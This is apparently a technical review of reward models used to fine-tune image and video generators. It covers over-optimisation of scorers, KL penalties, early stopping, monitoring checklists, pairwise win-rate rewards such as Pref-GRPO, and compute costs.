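A gradient is useful only if it points to what is wrong. *Diffusion-DRF* tested this by blurring, adding noise to or briefly freezing parts of 200 videos. When the target was a detailed answer, the damaged parts received 25% of the gradient, about 2.5 times their share of the video. With yes/no answers alone, they received 1.3 times their share. A VLM's gradient can thus be more informative when the target is a detailed answer, although much of it still falls on undamaged parts.

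### The return of differentiable rewards

SRPO, a 2025 method from researchers at Tencent, returned to reward backpropagation with CLIP-based scorers. ReFL trains only late denoising steps because an image estimated from an early step is too blurry to score. To train early steps too, SRPO adds recorded noise to a clean image. Arithmetic can then remove most of that noise exactly, leaving the generator to denoise only a small part. The result is clear enough to score even when the latent was very noisy, so the gradient can be used at early steps.

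SRPO also changes the reward to the difference between a picture's scores under two versions of the prompt, one with a desirable phrase added and one with an undesirable phrase. Features that raise both scores equally cancel out. This method relies on the scorer's text input, so it suits CLIP-based scorers well, but it can't correct a bias that affects the score for only one of the two prompts.

Another approach builds the scorer from a generator, which removes both the decoder and the VLM. A generator already turns noisy latents and prompts into internal features, and a small added network can learn to predict preferences from those features. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* did this for video in November 2025. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu et al.) introduced an image version, DiNa-LRM, in February 2026, based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

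DiNa-LRM learns from about 800,000 HPDv3 pairs. Training adds the same noise to both pictures' latents and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(2(2t² + 0.01))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is the noise level. If picture A scores 0.5 higher, the predicted probability is almost 1 with no noise, 0.73 at t = 0.4 and 0.62 at t = 0.8. The model therefore treats its judgements as less certain when noise hides more of the picture. To score a finished picture, it adds noise at t = 0.4, where it is more accurate than on a clean latent. It can also combine three noise levels, which takes more computation.

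The table compares its pairwise accuracy on HPDv3 with its average on three other test sets (ImageReward, HPDv2 and GenAI-Bench), calculated from the published results.

| Scorer | HPDv3 | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 65.7% | 70.7% |
| HPSv2 | 64.7% | 71.9% |
| UnifiedReward | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| HPSv3 | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| DiNa-LRM, one noise level | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | 74.9% | 71.7% |

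DiNa-LRM is competitive with VLM scorers, as Liu and colleagues describe it, mainly on HPDv3, the source of its training pairs. On the other test sets, it is about as accurate as the CLIP-based scorers and clearly less accurate than HPSv3. A version built on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev was less accurate on average than the one built on the 2-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion.

DiNa-LRM's advantage is that it needs less memory and computation during backpropagation. Liu and colleagues used ReFL to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, once with HPSv3 and once with DiNa-LRM. For one 1024 × 1024 image, DiNa-LRM reduced peak memory by 51.4% and the computation for the reward by 71.1%. PickScore, which was not used in training, also rose faster with DiNa-LRM over the 150 training steps. However, PickScore is only a proxy for human judgement, and both runs used the same settings, which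 may have suited one scorer better than the other.

A latent scorer works only with generators that share its latent space, so a generator with a different latent space needs a new scorer. The version trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium could also be used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. HPSv3 takes ordinary pictures, so it works with any generator. Latent scorers therefore make most sense for developers who plan to fine-tune one family of generators repeatedly and have the resources to train a scorer for it.

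## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation

Over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, happens when a generator's scores keep rising while people judge its pictures to be getting worse. It occurs with both VLM and CLIP-based scorers. The features that a generator exaggerates depend on the scorer, but distorted or duplicated objects appear with both kinds.

### Signs by reward

| Reward | Type of scorer | Typical drift in the pictures |
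|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | CLIP-based | over-saturated colours |
| UnifiedReward | VLM, written score | unnatural darkness |
| HPSv3 | VLM, added output layer | photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces; unrequested people |
| ORM | VLM, answer probability | simple scenes centred on the requested objects |
| Grounding DINO | object detector | simple scenes centred on the requested objects |

*Pref-GRPO* offers the closest thing to a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 and on UnifiedReward with the same prompts and settings. With HPSv2, the pictures became severely over-saturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160, while the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the pictures darkened more gradually. HPSv2 gives the pictures in a group more similar scores, so GRPO magnifies smaller differences, which may explain the earlier collapse. One comparison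 on one generator can't show that over-optimisation generally sets in later with VLM scorers.

The original generator scored 62.9% on GenEval, which measures how well pictures follow their prompts. The HPSv2 version scored 59.3% and the UnifiedReward version 67.3%. A generator can therefore get better at following prompts while its pictures drift towards an unwanted style.

HPSv3 can reward a picture that ignores the requested style. Su and colleagues show an example in which the prompt asks for a flat vector logo on a white background, but the generator fine-tuned with HPSv3 made a photorealistic portrait on a black one. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I*, the prompt asks only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 training steps, the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. Developers of competing scorers chose both examples, so the examples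 show that the drift happens but not how often.

Rewards that check for objects or lettering lead to different shortcuts. Liang and colleagues found missing or simplified backgrounds and repeated structures, which they consider typically more severe than the recurring styles and colours that preference scorers produce. The generator probably omits or simplifies backgrounds because a detector's score depends little on them.

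### Four rewards on Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues compared four rewards for training Janus-Pro, which generates a picture token by token instead of by denoising: HPSv2, Grounding DINO, ORM (a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt), and HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO. They trained the model for about 3,000 steps on each reward and tracked several other scorers during training.

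Training on a single reward mainly improved the scores closest to it. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the two measures of prompt-following, Grounding DINO and ORM. After about 1,200 steps, the measured scores began to collapse. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised that reward but lowered HPSv2, aesthetic scores and DeQA, a VLM-based measure of image quality.

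PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise in any run. VQAScore measures prompt-following but did not rise with ORM, which suggests that part of the ORM gain was specific to the ORM scorer. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures were still over-saturated.

All four rewards produced structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The trends were similar for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

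Despite these artifacts, all four rewards raised the smaller generator's realism score on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge. For the larger generator, HPSv2 lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and Grounding DINO lowered it to 0.517, while ORM and the combined reward raised it. A stronger generator may have more realism to lose. Hong and colleagues did not have people rate the trained generators, so it is unclear whether people would agree with GPT-4o.

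### Whether scorers detect artifacts

To find out why the rewards didn't prevent artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair shared a prompt, and human annotators judged that one had artifacts and the other didn't. A scorer got one point for rating the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie. The last column below leaves out ties.

| Scorer | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
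|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

HPSv2 does no better than guessing, and the aesthetic predictor tends to score the flawed picture higher. The VLM scorers' weakness is ties between clean and flawed pictures. UnifiedReward was wrong on only 24 pairs but gave equal scores on 92. In GRPO, a group of pictures with identical rewards produces no update, so such ties do not train the generator to avoid artifacts.

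Using a VLM evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself, since ImageReward, which is built on the older BLIP, did slightly better than UnifiedReward under this scoring rule. The test covers only one kind of fault, and a scorer that misses artifacts may still predict most ordinary preferences.

### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward, the best scorer in that test, is Hong and colleagues' own. It asks an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. Hong and colleagues improved the wording of the question using about 200 generated pictures labelled as clean or flawed:

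1. The VLM answers the current question for each picture, and the program collects the pictures on which it is wrong.
2. A language model examines samples of these mistakes, suggests what is wrong with the question and writes new versions.
3. The program scores every version and keeps the best few for the next round.

The scoring rule is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so confident mistakes are penalised most. The first version of the question was only whether the picture had unrealistic artifacts. The final version lists faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction for the VLM to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

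Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The table shows GPT-4o's realism scores on WISE.

| Training reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
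| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Realism improved in every case. With ArtifactReward, the larger generator trained on HPSv2 dropped from 0.653 to 0.582 for aesthetics, probably because its colours were less exaggerated. Its score for consistency with the prompt rose only slightly, from 0.416 to 0.426.

The 0.80 accuracy probably overstates how well ArtifactReward would do elsewhere. Hong and colleagues chose its question using similar pictures, and they don't say whether they kept the test pairs separate. ArtifactReward is also a VLM scorer, so a generator could learn to exploit it during longer training. Once it is part of the reward, it is no longer an independent check, so developers need another artifact test or human raters.

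### Whether larger reward models resist exploitation

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) claim that larger reward models are harder to exploit. Their scorer is asked whether a picture is better than a reference picture for the same prompt, and the score is the probability that it answers "yes". They built versions with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used them with ReFL, a backpropagation method, to fine-tune FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's image generator Seedream 3.0.

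The researchers' main evidence is the spread of rewards late in training. The spread narrowed early with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter scorers but stayed wide with the largest. The researchers interpret the wide spread as a sign of continued exploration and resistance to exploitation.

Reward spread is only indirect evidence of over-optimisation. The score is a probability, so if nearly every picture gets 0.98, the spread is small whether the pictures are excellent or exploit the scorer. A larger scorer may keep a wide spread because it gives less extreme probabilities. The researchers also measured the spread over 1,000 training iterations, so it may partly reflect differences between prompts.

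Human ratings give better evidence that larger scorers help. Raters checked whether pictures showed the key elements of 240 prompts, for a maximum score of 100:

| Size of reward model | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 73.6 | 84.8 |

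The 26-billion-parameter scorer gave the best result for both generators, although the gains for FLUX.1-dev were small beyond 2 billion parameters. It was also the most accurate on preference pairs from outside its training data, at 80.9% compared with 69.1% for the smallest scorer. Greater accuracy alone could explain the improvement, without any special resistance to exploitation. The ratings cover only prompt-following, so they wouldn't reveal darkened pictures or many kinds of artifact.

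A direct test would plot human ratings against reward at successive checkpoints (saved versions of the generator) for scorers of each size. If larger scorers are harder to exploit, human ratings should keep rising for longer when the generator is trained with them. Such published curves are hard to find, and *RewardDance* does not plot its ratings over training steps.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving far from the original model, may reduce the reward gain only slightly. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fine-tuned on PickScore with Flow-GRPO. PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it, so training with the penalty kept 91% of the gain. ImageReward, which was not part of the training reward, was slightly higher with the penalty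 (1.28 against 1.24).

However, the penalty may only delay over-optimisation. Liang and colleagues found that runs with and without it showed similar faults at comparable rewards. They judged this by eye, but it means that developers can't test a penalty fairly by comparing runs after the same number of steps, since the run with the penalty may look better only because it has gained less reward.

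Two papers make fairer comparisons by holding reward or diversity fixed. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) tries several penalty strengths and compares generators at the same reward. It measures diversity and drift from the original model over 64 images per prompt. It disregards a metric when judging a method whose reward uses the same encoder as that metric or a closely related one. *iADD* (2026) compares diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. In its tests, training with a KL penalty was more robust to exploitation than training without one, but did not match the paper's own method.

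The strength of the penalty also affects how much a model over-optimises. *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes versions of SDXL trained at strengths of 250, 500 and 750 as severely, moderately and mildly over-optimised, respectively. These values don't transfer to other training methods.

A penalty for drifting from the reference generator may not have to cover every picture. *GARDO* (2025) applies it to the pictures whose reward is most uncertain, which it estimates with other ready-made scorers, and reports that penalising about 10% of the pictures was enough to prevent over-optimisation. It also updates the reference generator during training so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling the generator back to its starting point.

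Another option is to keep the generator close to a set of training data. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* reports that 10,000 human evaluations and over a million GPU hours of experiments support one such method, DDRL. Most alternatives have less human evidence, but these figures don't measure how large the benefit was.

### Combining rewards

Combining rewards helps when one penalises the shortcut that another encourages, but it can't correct a fault that none of them penalises. Wang and colleagues added CLIP similarity to HPSv2, which raised the fine-tuned generator's GenEval score from 59.3% to 64.9%, slightly above the 62.9% it scored before fine-tuning. This reduced the over-saturation but did not remove it. In the Janus-Pro experiments, adding Grounding DINO to HPSv2 raised the larger generator's realism score from 0.475 to 0.570, but the images still had saturated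 colours and artifacts.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, attribute over-optimisation partly to using one target score for every prompt. A simple logo may never score as high as a detailed portrait, so pushing both towards the same score encourages the generator to take shortcuts on the logo. For each prompt, their method finds the pictures that no other candidate matches or beats on every scorer, and trains the generator towards those pictures' scores. They report a win rate of nearly 80% in human evaluations.

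Their method also uses GPT-4o to look for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, the system removes the weak scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The researchers classify scorers as weak or strong partly by accuracy on Pick-High, their own dataset, so the classification may favour their scorers.

### Early stopping

Stopping early can preserve much of the gain while avoiding most of the damage. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on CLIP similarity alone and tracked three other scorers. Their ICT scorer measures how much of the prompt a picture contains, and HP is their preference scorer. The table shows changes from the original generator.

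| Training step | CLIP (the reward) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Stopping at step 200 would have kept 47% of the final CLIP gain, with HPS and HP down by less than 0.1%. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP rose by only 0.7 points while HP fell by 3.4. A developer who checked only ICT would have seen no reason to stop, because ICT, like CLIP, measures how well the image matches the prompt.

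The right stopping point varies too much to copy from another run. With HPSv2 as the reward, quality collapsed at around step 160 on FLUX.1-dev, while scores on Janus-Pro began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The runs used different generators, training methods and batch sizes.

### Monitoring a training run

Other scorers can miss over-optimisation even when they played no part in training. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all rose in the runs that Wang and colleagues describe as over-optimised. With UnifiedReward as the reward, PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.88 and the aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.31, even though the pictures became unnaturally dark. Monitoring therefore needs several kinds of check, including people:

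1. Before training, set aside prompts that represent real use, including some for flat logos, dark scenes and plain styles. Generate pictures from the original with fixed starting noise, and save checkpoints regularly.

2. Score each checkpoint with models from other families that share neither the reward's backbone nor its training data. For a VLM reward, these could be a CLIP-based preference scorer, an object detector and a text reader. Add an artifact test, since the usual scorers often miss artifacts.

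3. Count how many pictures improve on every scorer and how many get worse on every scorer. Ba and colleagues call these shares the joint domination rate and the joint collapse rate. An average can rise because 60 pictures improve greatly while 40 get worse, and these counts make that easier to notice. They still miss any fault that none of the scorers detects.

4. Measure colour saturation, brightness and the share of pictures with unrequested people. These checks are cheap and target known drifts.

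5. For a few dozen prompts, generate 64 pictures each and compute the average distance between their image embeddings. Use an encoder unrelated to the reward. A falling distance means that the pictures are becoming more alike.

6. Have people compare each new checkpoint with the last accepted one, without knowing which is which. Comparing only with the original can hide a decline. If people preferred an earlier checkpoint to the original 70% of the time and prefer the current one 60% of the time, the generator is probably past its best. With 100 independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, and with 400 it is about 5.

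7. Set the stopping rule before training. For example, pause if two held-out scorers fall at two consecutive checks, if diversity falls by more than a chosen amount, or if people prefer the last accepted checkpoint in more than 55% of 400 comparisons. If the human check confirms a decline, return to that checkpoint and change the reward before continuing. Raise the reward's score further only if people also prefer the new pictures.

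## Replacing single scores with pairwise comparisons

Changing the form of the reward can also limit over-optimisation. Pref-GRPO, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2025 and revised in 2026, rewards each image for how often it beats the other images made from the same prompt in pairwise comparisons. It did better on benchmarks than training on scores, but most of the gain probably came from using a different judge.

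### How Pref-GRPO works

The generator makes a group of images for one prompt. A judge, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair and names the better image. In a group of G images, the win rate of image i is

w_i = (comparisons that image i wins) / (G − 1).

With four images, each takes part in three comparisons, so an image that wins two has a win rate of 0.67. GRPO then uses the win rates instead of scores.

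### The "illusory advantage" argument

Wang and colleagues argue that scoring images separately leads to over-optimisation:

1. Images made from one prompt look alike, so a scorer gives them nearly equal scores.
2. GRPO divides the differences between these scores by their standard deviation, which is very small.
3. Tiny differences, which may only reflect the scorer's errors or biases, therefore become large advantages.
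4. The generator learns to exaggerate whatever caused the differences, such as saturated colours.

They call the result an "illusory advantage". Win rates should prevent it, they argue, because win rates spread out between 0 and 1 and so have a much larger standard deviation. A group of four nearly equal scores puts this to the test:

| Image | Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
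|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3101 | −1.07 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.3103 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.3102 | −0.53 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.3106 | +1.60 | 1 | +1.34 |

The argument is right that the scores, which differ by at most 0.0005, produce advantages as large as those of a group with obvious differences in quality. But the win rates' advantages are no smaller overall, even though their standard deviation is about 2,000 times that of the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation always gives values whose squares average 1, so a wider spread can't shrink the updates by itself.

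The paper also derives a gradient size proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. This holds only if the differences between scores stay fixed while σ shrinks. If every difference becomes ten times smaller, σ does too, and the advantages stay the same.

Some software doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. According to *CANDOR* (2026), Flow-GRPO's code uses the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.01, the four scores would give advantages of only −0.02, 0, −0.01 and +0.03, and the group would barely affect the generator. Win rates would remove this protection, because any four images ranked without ties have win rates of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, however similar they are. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a global standard deviation to fine-tune Stable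 Diffusion 3.5 Medium but turned this setting off for FLUX.1-dev. The setting is therefore worth checking first when developers suspect an illusory advantage.

### How win rates could still help

Win rates ignore how much better one image is than another, which limits the influence of extreme scores. If one of eight images scores far above seven equal ones, its advantage is 2.65. If a judge ranks all eight without ties or contradictions, the best image's advantage is always 1.53. This reduces the effect on training of images that get extreme scores by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, but also of images that really are far better than the rest.

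A judge may also rank images more reliably when it compares two at a time than when it scores each alone. This would help most in groups of similar images, where scoring errors can easily change the order.

Neither effect removes a consistent bias. If a judge favours dark images, the darkest image wins most of its comparisons, and the generator learns to make darker images.

Win rates also let training continue when scores would no longer differ. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) notes that GRPO stagnates at that point. UnifiedReward-Think can't declare a tie, so its win rates nearly always differ. However, this means the generator also trains on arbitrary rankings of equally good images.

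### Results on FLUX.1-dev

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with 64 H20 GPUs. The generator made eight images per prompt from the same starting noise, which probably made the images more alike and their scores closer together. For comparison, they also trained versions on ordinary scores, using Flow-GRPO and the same prompts.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
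|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP similarity | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 |

On UniGenBench, Pref-GRPO scored 5.84 points higher than UnifiedReward. The largest gains were in lettering, from 34.4 to 47.1, and logical reasoning, from 32.1 to 44.1. Grammar, which includes negation and pronouns, improved by less than a point.

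Gemini 2.5 Pro, UniGenBench's evaluator, may share some preferences with the VLM judge used in training. It also wrote the training prompts in the same way as the test prompts. In a check of 400 of its judgements, 83% matched the majority of five human annotators. The lead on GenEval, which uses an object detector, is smaller at 3.25 points, but it suggests that the improvement isn't only due to agreement between two VLMs.

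The evidence that Pref-GRPO prevents over-optimisation is weaker. Wang and colleagues show examples in which its images avoid the over-saturation seen after training with HPSv2 and the darkness seen after training with UnifiedReward. Pref-GRPO also has the highest PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic scores, but those scores also rose in the runs that over-optimised. The paper reports no human ratings of the fine-tuned generators' images.

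### Separating the format from the judge

The comparison between UnifiedReward and Pref-GRPO varies both the judge and the form of the reward. Pref-GRPO uses UnifiedReward-Think, which has had further training and reasons before judging, while UnifiedReward scores images with little or no reasoning.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the judge the same. They scored each image with UnifiedReward and counted the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner. This preserves the order of the images and discards only the size of the differences between their scores.

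| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Turning the scores into win rates accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench. Even that 0.70-point gain is uncertain, because the paper reports a score of 61.30 for the original FLUX.1-dev in one table and 60.97 in another.

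Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor, because images from the win-rate version darkened much less in their examples. Win rates may well reduce this kind of drift, but the change of judge evidently matters far more for prompt following.

The other 5.14 points could come from comparing images side by side, from the reasoning or from the judge's extra training. UnifiedReward can also compare two images directly, so a run with it as the pairwise judge would help separate these causes, but the paper doesn't report one. The large gains in lettering and logic suggest that reasoning contributed, because both require careful checking.

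Converting existing scores into win rates needs no extra calls to a judge, so developers who already have a scorer can try it before running pairwise comparisons.

### Whether comparing is more accurate than scoring

Two other papers tested the same models in both formats, though only as judges and not as rewards for training a generator. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, measured agreement with human choices on GenAI-Bench's generated images:

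| Judge | Scoring each image | Comparing two images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| GLM 4.6V Flash | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 50.7% | 61.9% |
| UnifiedReward (Qwen3-VL-8B version) | 64.2% | 67.0% |

Ties probably explain part of the difference, since two of the scoring results are below chance. Bai and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B gave both images the same score in 40.9% of GenAI-Bench pairs. It was right on 58.9% of the remaining pairs. The same model reached 66.1% in what appears to be a direct comparison of the images, so comparing seems to improve accuracy beyond the gain from avoiding ties.

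Comparisons are also more repeatable than single scores. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B five times on the same GenAI-Bench pairs and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.73 for scoring and 0.86 for comparing.

Training can offset much of the disadvantage of scoring. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to write a checklist for each image, assess the image against it and give a score. Its accuracy on GenAI-Bench rose to 71.2% without ties, or 68.4% with half a point for each tie. Comparing images may help little, or even hurt, if the judge already has preference training. On a test of edited images, UnifiedReward's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.3% when it compared images instead of scoring them.

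Comparisons may also improve rankings of generators. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to compare seven image-editing models, then ranked the models by Elo rating. This ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from LMArena, a public voting site, while a ranking based on GPT-4.1's separate scores had a correlation of only 0.36. However, the comparisons and the separate scores came from different judges, most of the separate scores were taken from other papers, and seven models are too few for a precise correlation.

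### Position bias and contradictory verdicts

Eight images form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge receives each pair in both orders. Pref-GRPO's published request counts come to 28 per group, so each pair went to the judge in only one order.

The order of the two images can change which one the model chooses. Bai and colleagues swapped the images in pairs from the image-editing part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed its choice in 25.5% of pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B in 44.1% and Qwen3.5-9B in 54.7%. Accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, since Qwen3.5-9B was right about 51% of the time in each order.

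In the extreme case, a judge always chooses the image shown first. If the program always puts the lower-numbered image first, image 1 gets a win rate of 1 and image 8 gets 0. GRPO then makes a full-sized update based only on the numbering. If the program instead runs each pair in both orders and gives each image half a win when the verdicts conflict, all eight images get 0.5 and the generator doesn't change.

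Li and colleagues use this rule in GenArena and don't let the judge declare ties itself. When allowed to, Qwen3-VL-8B declared a tie in nearly 40% of the pairs where people had a clear preference. Its accuracy on those pairs was 54.9%, compared with 83.9% when it had to choose.

Verdicts can also be intransitive, as when image A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that verdicts on written answers were intransitive more often when the models being compared were close in quality, and when the judge was weaker. Images from one generator are often close in quality too, so image judges probably have the same problem, though measurements are hard to find.

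A cycle among three images gives each a win rate of 0.5 and causes no update, which is reasonable if the judge can't rank them. In larger groups, contradictions can hide real differences. If the judge mistakenly prefers image 1 to image 4 in the group of four above, images 2 and 4 both have a win rate of 0.67, so the best image gets the same reward as the second best.

Random mistakes in the comparisons have a limited effect because each of the eight images is compared with the other seven. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, Pref-GRPO's UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the 63.62 for UnifiedReward. The test doesn't cover consistent mistakes, such as a preference for dark images, which don't average out across comparisons.

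### Designs that need fewer calls

| Design | Calls for 8 images | Calls for 16 images |
|---|---|---|
| Score each image | 8 | 16 |
| Compare every pair in one order | 28 | 120 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 56 | 240 |
| Compare each image with one outside reference | 8 | 16 |
| Compare each image with two others, in a ring | 8 | 16 |
| Rank the whole group at once | 1 | 1 |

Running calls in parallel reduces the delay. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, computing the rewards for one training step took 7 seconds with pairwise comparisons and 3 seconds with scores. With 16 images per prompt, comparisons took 22 seconds and scores took 5. The same group's February 2026 paper, UnifiedReward-Flex, again uses win rates to train generators.

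Wu and colleagues report that training with the *RewardDance* scorer, which rates each image against a reference, raised GenEval scores by 0.10 for Seedream 3.0 and 0.09 for FLUX.1-dev, on a scale from 0 to 1. If almost every image clearly beats the reference, the rewards are again nearly equal, so the choice of reference matters. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses reference images without a VLM judge. It trains a second model to distinguish high-quality reference images from generated ones, and rewards the generator for images that this model classifies as references.

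When each image is compared with only a few others, its win rate depends heavily on which ones are chosen. With two comparisons per image, an average image that is compared with the two worst gets a win rate of 1, the same as the best image. Bai and colleagues give this dependence as a reason to prefer scoring each image separately. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results, as GenArena does for whole generators, could partly correct for the opponents' strength, but two comparisons per image leave little data for the fit.

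**Ranking the whole group.** A single call could rank all eight images, but the judge would have to keep track of them all, and position bias could affect the entire ranking. The closest evidence from 2026 is *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, which found that training a judge was more stable when it was rewarded for ranking a batch correctly than for single pairs. This doesn't show that such rankings would work as rewards for an image generator.

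Bai and colleagues used pairwise comparisons only to train their scorer, which still rates each image alone. For each of about 4,000 preference pairs, the scorer wrote eight evaluations of each image. An evaluation of the preferred image was rewarded if its score exceeded the other image's average score by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.05 and an average of 0.60, for example, a score of 0.70 was rewarded and 0.62 was not. A score of 0.95 received no more reward than 0.70, so the reward didn't encourage extreme scores. When trained with a Bradley–Terry reward instead, the scorer pushed its scores to the extremes.

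(The term "pairwise reward" can also refer to a scorer that rates images separately. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) uses it for one trained on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.)

Fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev with Bai and colleagues' scorer raised its GenEval result by 7 points, from 66% to 73%, while Pref-GRPO gained 7.6 points. These results suggest that a well-trained scorer can achieve similar gains with 8 calls for every 28 that Pref-GRPO needs. They don't show which reward is better, because the two experiments used different prompts, image sizes and training settings.

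## Budgeting for cost, speed and reproducibility

Developers can run a CLIP-based scorer or an open VLM scorer on their own GPUs, or pay for each judgement by a proprietary model through a company's API. The differences in cost matter little for ranking generators, but they can make some scorers too expensive for fine-tuning.

### Speed, memory and price

CLIP is fast even on older hardware. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports 312 pictures per second on one A100 for ViT-L/14 and 1,800 for the smaller ViT-B/32. PickScore and HPSv2 use ViT-H/14, whose image encoder has 633 million parameters. *Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists about 304 million for the ViT-L/14 image encoder. If speed falls in proportion to size, ViT-H/14 should process about 150 pictures per second on an A100 (312 × 304/633).

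HPSv3 is more than ten times slower by this estimate. *DiT-Reward* (2026) measured 89 milliseconds per 512 × 512 picture, or 11 pictures per second, and peak memory use of 16.0 GB on one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU. The test scored one picture at a time, so larger batches would probably be faster. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, the VLM that picked the best candidate took 0.04 seconds per picture on an A100, or 25 pictures per second.

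Judges that generate text are even slower, because a VLM produces one token at a time. UnifiedReward takes about one second to give a direct answer and three to give an answer with a brief reason. But a model can score several qualities separately without generating text. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes a scorer for answers about images that computes all the scores in one pass, using added layers 0.25% the size of its 7-billion-parameter backbone.

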